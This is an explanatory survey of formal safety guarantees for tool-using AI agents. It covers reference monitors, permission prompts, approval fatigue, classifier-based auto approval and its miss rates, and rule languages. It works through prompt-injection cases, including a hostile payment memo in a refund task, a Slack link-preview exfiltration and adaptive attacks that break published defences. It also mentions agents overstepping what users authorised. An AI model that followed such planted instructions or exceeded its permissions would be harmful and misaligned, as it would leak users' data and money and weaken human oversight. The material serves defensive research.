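# Formal safety guarantees for AI agents that use tools, without heavy manual specification or constant user approval

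## What a safety guarantee for a tool-using agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request to run a function with given arguments, such as reading a file, sending an email or transferring money. A formal safety guarantee for an agent is a mathematical proof that certain tool calls, or certain sequences of them, never run, whatever text the model produces. Software outside the model enforces the guarantee, and people in computer security have decades of experience with such software.

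The hard part is specifying what the software should forbid. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can set its permissions once. An agent gets a new task with every request, and rules that suit one task may be wrong for the next. So people write rules, label data or approve doubtful actions one by one, and the more of this an agent needs, the less work it saves. Much recent research aims to reduce this human effort without giving up the proof.

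### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for people "by calling tools in a loop". Ordinary software around the model places the user's request in the model's context (the text the model reads), along with descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call. If it produces a call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The output of one tool can therefore influence everything the model does afterwards, including which tool it picks next and what arguments it supplies (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*).

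That makes prompt injection possible. An attacker plants text in data the agent will read, such as a web page, a PDF or the body of an email, to make the agent act for the attacker. The attacker needs no access to the model or the user's account.

Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that programmers solved this by setting the query's structure before inserting the user's input. This works because SQL's grammar lets a parser tell commands from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions.

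A small hypothetical example shows the difficulty. A user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent has three tools: `list_transactions`, which returns recent payments with their memos, `send_money` and `send_email`. An outsider has made a tiny payment to the user's account and used the memo to instruct the agent to send the outsider money.

The request includes neither a recipient nor an amount, so the agent has to find both in the transaction list, which contains text the outsider wrote. This is a data-dependent task, meaning that its next steps can't be chosen without reading data found along the way. Removing `send_money` doesn't help, because the refund needs it as much as the theft does. Even a model that ignores the memo might pay the wrong person, because the outsider has also sent money, perhaps in the same week. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*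 (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, makes the general point that planted data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent obeys no outside instruction.

### Defences that lower the odds

Developers first tried to defend agents by rewording prompts, training models to ignore planted instructions, or putting a second model in front to detect attacks. Researchers usually test how well these defences work on a test bed called AgentDojo.

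*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack team; a travel agency; and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs, presumably in an enlarged version.) The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email body. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. The benchmark uses code instead of a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

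AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any harmful side effect, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. The banking tasks are similar to the refund example, and one of the attacker goals there is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. One of the defences Debenedetti and colleagues tried was a simple filter in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside data. Attack success fell to 7.5%. But in 17% of the cases, the tools that the task requires are also enough for the attack, as they are for the refund agent.

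For a while, many defences did very well against AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that such results are weak evidence of security. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's safeguards), revising each attack based on how the defence responded. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time under these adaptive attacks.

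On AgentDojo, some defences that stopped almost all standard attacks failed against almost all adaptive ones. Two defences that reword or repeat parts of the prompt had let through as few as 1% of standard attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of the four detectors, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 human participants found a working attack in every case tested. The attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. But they do show that success against standard attacks isn't enough to conclude that a defence stops attacks in general.

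Models have since become more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but success rates ranged only from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

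Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then set a team of cooperating AI attackers on 100 new scenarios. The most resistant model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, and in 66% when they had the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three open-weight models in 1% each. At 150 queries, Argon resisted in every scenario when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, but in 87% when Argon itself was. The test may understate how well the models would resist in practice. The attackers' target actions were harmless, so a model could not rely on recognising danger, and the researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model.

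The underlying trouble with any defence of this type is that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that is right 99% of the time, which an attacker has an even chance of getting past after about 70 independent attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some scenarios must be much harder than others. The success rate still rises with more attempts, and someone who plants text in public web pages can try as often as they like.

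### A monitor outside the model

The alternative is to stop relying on the model's good behaviour. An operating system checks each request a program makes, whether or not the program is malicious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for handling agents the same way, treating the model as an untrusted component.

A reference monitor is software outside the model that checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. A policy is a formal rule that says which tool calls, sequences of calls or data flows are allowed. The idea of a reference monitor goes back to a 1972 report by J. P. Anderson for the US Air Force, and Narisetty and colleagues restate his three requirements. The monitor must be invoked on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

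In security engineering, the trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For an agent, these include the monitor, the policy, the underlying operating system and isolation software, and any data labels the policy uses. Designers deliberately leave out the model. If a designer lets a second language model make the final decision to allow or refuse an action, that model joins the trusted computing base, and the arithmetic of the 99% check applies again.

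The guarantee itself is short enough to write down. Call the sequence of tool calls that have run so far, with their arguments, the trace τ. Let *P* be the set of traces that the policy allows, and suppose that it includes the empty trace. When the model requests a call *e*, the monitor *M* runs it only if the extended trace τ*e* is in *P*. Write Run(*M*, *A*, *x*) for the trace that results when a model *A* works behind the monitor on inputs *x*, where *x* includes anything an attacker has planted. Then:

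for every model *A* and all inputs *x*, Run(*M*, *A*, *x*) ∈ *P*.

The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. Before anything has run, the trace is empty and therefore allowed. Suppose the trace so far is allowed and the model requests another call. If the monitor runs the call, the longer trace is in *P*, because that was the condition for running it. If the monitor refuses, the trace doesn't change. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves this kind of inductive step for rules about the order of calls, and *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) completes the induction for any finite trace that a hostile model might generate. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about the model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has a similar theorem, which assumes only that the monitor observes every action and that the software correctly turns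 those actions into events the monitor can check.

The guarantee does not depend on why the model takes an action, so it covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. Doshi and colleagues give a hypothetical example without an attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent emails a colleague to move the meeting and gives the treatment as the reason. A rule against emailing private event details to people who are not attending would block that email, regardless of who or what prompted it.

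### What has to be true for the proof to matter

A result of this kind guarantees that no forbidden action occurs, provided that the policy, the labels and the trusted computing base are correct. These three assumptions fail in different ways, so each needs to be examined separately.

Suppose the policy for the refund allows at most one transfer. The theorem then rules out a second transfer, but not a first one to the outsider. Let *P* be the set of traces the policy allows and *W* the set the user would accept. The theorem guarantees that the trace is in *P*, so the policy protects the user only if *P* ⊆ *W*. Nobody has *W* written down. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended, and lists checking this as an open research problem.

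*Tether* (2026) describes writing a realistic policy as "tedious and error-prone". It uses the proof assistant Lean to show that a hand-written policy preserves seven stated properties over traces of any length. A reviewer can then read the seven properties instead of the whole policy, but someone still has to decide whether they are the right ones.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. A label marks who may read a piece of data or whether its source is trusted, and policies such as "no private data to outsiders" rely on it. If a label is wrong, the monitor can make the wrong decision even when it applies the policy correctly. Narisetty and colleagues observe that labelling schemes nearly always treat the user's input as trusted, which is a mistake when someone has tricked the user into pasting in an outsider's text.

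Every action must also pass through the monitor, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. The theorem doesn't cover actions that reach the network, files or money by another route. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a shared package service supplied such a route. Finally, the monitor and everything it runs on must work as designed. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an assessment holds only for one version of the trusted parts, one set of request types and a policy written for them. Agents often acquire new tools, and changing the interface or the trusted parts requires a new assessment.

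There is much less evidence on how such monitors fare against adaptive attackers than there is for model-side defences. Narisetty and colleagues complain that the published results for monitors rest mostly on fixed attacks, a practice that had misled people before. They tested Progent, which checks each call against symbolic rules, using a small open model as the agent. Progent cut average attack success on three AgentDojo settings from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-made adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The share of user tasks solved under attack also fell, from 45.2% to about 26%. The test used one weak adaptive attack and one weak model, was run by a company that builds agent security tools, and has not been peer reviewed. If the check itself worked, the remaining attacks can only have succeeded because their calls were allowed by the rules, which a language model writes in Progent.

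Two other studies had similar results. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that PIGuard, which blocked every standard attack in its test with GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of adaptive attacks, while some defences built on system-level principles still gave protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that evolved over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, that experiment concerned secrets leaking into chat replies, which are easier to filter than tool calls whose harm depends on the context.

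### Nothing forbidden happens, and perhaps nothing else either

A monitor that refuses every call satisfies the theorem perfectly. The trace stays empty, the empty trace is allowed, and the refund never happens.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A monitor can enforce a safety property by refusing any call that would break it, but it has no similar way to make a model act. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. A monitor can block a write that lacks an earlier read, but it cannot ensure that the agent reads the file afterwards. *Soteria* therefore has the agent submit a plan, and checks before execution that every successful path through the plan contains the required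 follow-up.

Even that secures only the obligations someone has written down. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, *Soteria* had no rule violations with any of four models and finished between 9.3% and 18.6% of the tasks. The best agent without a monitor finished 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. Counting only tasks finished without a violation, the monitored agents did about as well as or better than the best unmonitored one, but they still failed more than four tasks in five.

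Refusing an action sometimes causes the task to fail. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checking caught non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, but agents then frequently ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), concludes that no current system reliably gets from blocking unsafe actions to completing tasks safely. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, describes cases where a check raised task success by blocking a call that would have silently damaged the records and made the task impossible to complete.

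### Where people do the work

The theorem takes *P* as given. In practice people supply it, and they do so at three different moments.

Part of the work is labeling each tool with what it can do and how far to trust what it returns. For example, a label might state that the memo in a bank transaction is text from a stranger, or that `send_email` carries data out of the account. Doshi and colleagues find that existing systems get these labels either by hand, which is laborious, or by inference, which is unreliable. They propose that toolmakers ship labels with their tools through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Users would then have less to do, but they would have to trust the toolmakers' labels.

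Each task also adds work because it needs its own rules. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. A tight policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change again. The specification burden is the work of writing policies and labels and keeping them current.

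An approval is a user's yes or no to a single action, given when the agent proposes it. Approvals are appealing because users don't have to anticipate what the agent will do, but people pay less attention as the requests repeat, a decline known as approval fatigue.

Reducing one kind of work, whether writing rules, labeling data or approving actions, tends to increase another. If the designer of the refund agent wants no approvals, either a rule must specify the right recipient before anyone has looked at the transaction list, or labels must separate the fields the bank vouches for from those a stranger filled in. If nobody labels the fields, the monitor cannot distinguish an account number taken from the bank's own record from one copied out of a memo, so it must refuse both or ask the user about both. If nobody writes rules for the particular task, the agent must rely on a general rule,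 such as asking before any payment to a new recipient, and the user has to approve more actions. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks in which untrusted data must drive an important action as the deepest open problem in the area, and they note that the current answer is to ask the user.

Doshi and colleagues propose dividing the agent's possible actions into those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it permits without asking, and the rest, which it refers to the user. The user is then asked only about cases that matter, but someone has to decide the other cases in advance, through a rule or a label.

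Several research groups have built systems in which a language model writes those rules and labels. The monitor enforces a machine-written policy as strictly as a human-written one. But the policy is part of the trusted computing base, so any error the model makes in writing it is an error in *P*, and the proof still succeeds.

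## How well people judge approval requests

Asking the user for approval avoids the need to write rules for every task. A monitor can block every payment, deletion or shell command until the user approves it, and can enforce this as strictly as any other policy. But the proof then shows only that someone clicked "allow" before the action ran. The system still relies on the user to judge whether the action is acceptable, which makes the user part of the trusted computing base.

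Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may access, and 14 let them write some kind of policy.

### What the user is asked

Many agents ask for approval before each risky action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. Wang and colleagues say that one request to refactor an authentication module can set off dozens of these prompts.

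An approval prompt usually shows the command, and the user has to work out what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and attributed 31 partly to uninformative prompts. Approving a request to run `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, even though the request looks routine. In 80 of the reports, users had turned approval off, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

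Users can reduce the number of prompts by approving more than one action at a time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes how two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, distinguish one-off approval from permission for the rest of the session or longer. An always-allow rule goes further and covers every later action of the same kind, so the user sees no prompt when those actions run.

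These settings don't always work as labelled. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, but under "Needs approval" it once created an email draft without asking. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not revoke access to a folder within a session, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings.

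Some agents also present a plan before they start, written in ordinary language instead of as a series of commands, and the user accepts or rejects it as a whole. Approving a plan doesn't settle every detail, though, because the agent may only discover the arguments of its tool calls while carrying out the plan.

A sandbox removes many approval requests by isolating the agent's commands from the network and most of the file system. Commands inside the sandbox run without approval. The protection comes from the isolation software, so it doesn't weaken when the user gets tired. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone must configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

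### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

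The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Letting the testers veto commands alongside the classifier would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Approval fatigue showed up within single sessions. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the moment of the swap, so part of the drop could reflect differences between people with long sessions and people with short ones.

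Planting a known error is a reasonable way to measure oversight, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends it for checking whether users still catch mistakes. But Anthropic ran this test to justify a change to its own product, and it compared the human testers with a classifier it had built. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to care about damage and knew less about which commands were out of place. A developer who might lose a week's work could well do better. Even the early figure of 17% is very low, though, and people would have to improve a lot to come near the classifier's result on these commands.

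People did much better in a smaller independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. They read plain-language descriptions and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for actions that went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of routine ones. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

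### What people do in ordinary use

Anthropic also reported that, in real use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't show that users are careless. If 97% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read plans more critically. But someone can reject a plan because it would build the wrong feature, so the figure doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

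The settings users choose are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

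In a user study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts and only 3 read prompts carefully. That makes past approvals poor evidence of what people want. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that learns from a user's earlier decisions to predict later ones. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A model trained on such approvals could learn the effects of these influences as well as the user's preferences.

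Something similar may happen when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for changes from Copilot and 3.8 points for those from Devin, but by no more than 2 points for Codex and Cursor, which had few repeat reviewers. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, the rise was similar for each agent. This could be because the reviewers changed or because the agents' code improved in general.

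*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may work for edits that are easy to undo, but interrupting the agent can't stop a payment that has already gone through.

### A classifier in place of the user

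Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which the classifier approves or denies requests. Auto mode became the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

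According to Anthropic, actions that only read or search run immediately, as do some other routine ones. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If this first pass flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at length before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4% of them.

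The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier. It also leaves out tool results, where an attacker's text would appear. A separate filter scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This lets the agent keep working after a false alarm, and the user gets far fewer prompts.

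There is a good case for this arrangement, since the classifier doesn't get tired and many of its users had already stopped checking requests. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

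Resistance to prompt injection is harder to credit to auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode. The attacks were also optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. Nasr and colleagues' results for earlier defences show how misleading such tests can be.

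Auto mode provides no formal guarantee, because a language model makes the final decision. In effect, the classifier estimates *W*, the set of traces the user would accept, directly from the conversation. This is the right target and spares the user from writing a policy, but no theorem limits how often the estimate is wrong. A proof can, however, cover rules in the user's settings that forbid an action, because ordinary software applies them before the classifier runs.

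### How often the classifier is wrong

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the system allows. It varies enormously with the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Version | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases | 52 actions in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised | Early version, classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic cases | 1,000 generated attempts to send private data out | Same | 5.7% |
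| Ji and colleagues | 142 unsafe actions arising from deliberately ambiguous requests | April 2026 study, Sonnet 4.6 as the agent | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Reported August 2026 | 11% |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 12%, then 7% |

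The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then ran a second set that it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is better evidence of progress than the fall in the overall miss rate from 12% to 7%, which includes attacks Anthropic had already studied. The 7% is not an estimate of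 the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would be likely to do unprompted.

The highest figure comes from the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files, and fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised for each. They placed these targets next to similar ones the agent was not allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 115 of the 142 unsafe ones ran.

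Auto mode exempts certain kinds of actions by design, so the classifier checked only 160 of those 253 actions. It missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their test to be difficult, while Anthropic sampled mistakes from real work. Vague wording doesn't fully explain the failures. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, with a low of 72.7% in between. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then, but nobody has reported how the newer version performs on these requests. Ji and colleagues also didn't have human reviewers judge the actions, so we can't tell from their test whether people would have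 done better.

### Fewer and better-informed questions

If people approve carelessly because they get too many prompts, asking less often might help. Yan tested one way of doing this. Thirty-five participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the total time people spent, including setting the rules, didn't fall reliably. Protection also got worse. The share of actions beyond the task that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved everything one by one. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran.

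In 56 cases, an "ask" rule sent participants a proposed action that they had earlier said the agent should never take. They approved 24. Some approvals may have been sensible, since Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as going too far, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Participants who set rules also saw only the prompts those rules produced, so the study can't show that having rules made them more permissive. But it gives little reason to expect that fewer prompts alone will make people more careful.

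For a third group in the same study, a model reviewed the actions first. It correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who still approved 46.1% of them. Referring doubtful actions to a person only helps if the person can tell what is wrong with them.

Wang and colleagues therefore focus largely on when and how the software asks. They propose checking a request for ambiguity before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the task, instead of interrupting halfway through. For the refund, this might mean first asking what to do if several people sent money last week. They also suggest running low-risk actions automatically and making it easier to withdraw permissions, which now tend only to accumulate. Other researchers would ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving an action.

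Browser warnings about insecure websites are a precedent for approval requests. Most people ignored the early versions, and researchers got better results by simplifying the language, showing warnings less often and making the safe choice automatic. For agents, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, because the software practitioners it studied considered this when deciding. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a particular range of uses, so that a hasty click permits less.

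Wang and colleagues argue that people can't be removed from these decisions entirely, because a request like "fix this bug" leaves out things that only the user knows and that no model, however capable, can supply. That argument still seems sound. They also take the fact that none of the 21 products they studied relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe as a sign that the industry had learned to depend on people. The spread of auto mode as a default has considerably weakened this second argument.

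Michael and Roesner see the same choice between constant prompts and automatic review that users can barely inspect or control. They looked for an alternative in 21 research proposals for letting users set permissions. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Twelve reduce the work of specifying permissions, for example by accepting plain language or predicting the rules. Of those twelve, five emphasise deterministic enforcement and two formally define their rules, but none do both.

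## Rules written by hand

People can write rules in advance and have a reference monitor apply them to every tool call, instead of approving actions one by one. How much they have to write depends on the form of the rules, and even more on how many different jobs the agent has.

### Three kinds of rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. This Bob is the user's son, who gets money regularly, but the user may know other Bobs, such as a new colleague. The following rule guards against a mix-up:

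```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the user has to inspect any transfer to someone outside the family. AgentSpec hooks into the loop that runs the agent. Just before an action runs, it finds the rules whose trigger matches and carries out a rule's response if all of that rule's conditions are true. Besides asking the user, a response can stop the agent, run a preset action or have a language model reconsider the step, though reconsidering gives no guarantee because the model may make the same mistake again. An action that no rule catches goes ahead. The checks took a few milliseconds in tests, while the agents' runs averaged between 10 and 25 seconds.

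The rule is short because the difficult part is in `is_to_family_member`, an ordinary Python function. A developer has to supply that function and an up-to-date list of the family's accounts.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write rules about the arguments of a call. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. For a hypothetical agent that pays household bills, two rules in roughly Progent's notation would be:

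```
forbid send_money when { 100 < amount },
    fallback request user inspection
allow send_money when { recipient in ["landlord", "power company"] }
```

Suppose the agent tries to pay the landlord $80. The monitor takes the rules for `send_money`, fills in the amount and recipient, and checks the forbid rules first. The amount is under the limit, so the monitor checks the allow rule, which matches, and the payment goes through. A payment of $150 to the landlord triggers the forbid rule and its fallback, which refers the decision to the user. A payment of $80 to a stranger matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it, as it does any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message and can try something else. An organisation can also set rules that stay fixed for every task, and narrower rules added later can't lift its prohibitions.

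A Progent rule checks one call at a time, but some harm comes only from a sequence of calls. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in two widely used agent systems. A user asks the agent to summarise a spreadsheet of customer feedback and send the summary to the user's own Slack account, which seems to keep the data inside the company. But an attacker has submitted feedback containing an instruction to add a link with the spreadsheet's contents encoded in the web address. Slack automatically opens the link to show a preview, which sends the contents to the attacker's server. The providers fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

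The researchers, from the company Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, prevent this leak with a rule over the whole trace. In slightly shortened form, it is:

```
raise "Data leakage risk" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out.tool is tool:gsheets_read
    call is tool:send_slack_message({ link_preview: true })
```

Before a call runs, the analyser tries assigning every pair of entries in the trace, including the proposed call, to `out` and `call`. If a pair meets all the conditions, the analyser raises the error and blocks the proposed call. In general, a rule has a set of variables *V* and a set of conditions *C*, and it fires if some assignment of trace entries to the variables makes every condition in *C* true. With two variables and *n* entries, there are at most *n*² assignments to try.

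The arrow means only that one entry came before the other, not that any information passed between them. This hardly matters for the Slack rule, because the agent can send the same message with previews switched off. But another of the paper's rules bans running code after reading an email, so once the agent reads any email, even a lunch invitation, it can't run code for the rest of the session. Tracking the data itself allows finer distinctions but requires more machinery.

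### Exact checks of inexact conditions

A monitor can apply a rule exactly and still miss the harm if the rule's condition describes that harm poorly. This is a particular problem when the tool runs arbitrary code. Wang, Poskitt and Sun suggest, for example, that a developer could detect file deletion by looking for a command such as `rm` in the agent's program. A program that deletes files some other way would pass that check without breaking any rule.

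Their own test gives some idea of the error rates. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote one rule for each category. The category counts add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, the code did not contain the fault the instruction had asked for, so there was nothing to flag. The rules let through 31 of the other 364 programs, including 22 in a single category, side-channel vulnerabilities. They also flagged 58 programs that the researchers judged harmless on inspection, including all 24 in the category for unsafe deserialization (rebuilding stored data objects in a way that can run hidden code).

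Balunović and colleagues let a rule's conditions call a classifier, such as one that detects personal information. Such a rule is only as reliable as the classifier.

### From a hazard to a rule

None of these languages helps people anticipate an attack that uses the link preview. For that, Doshi and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers apply to aircraft and self-driving cars. Engineers use it to look for harm that arises from how components interact, including when every component works as designed.

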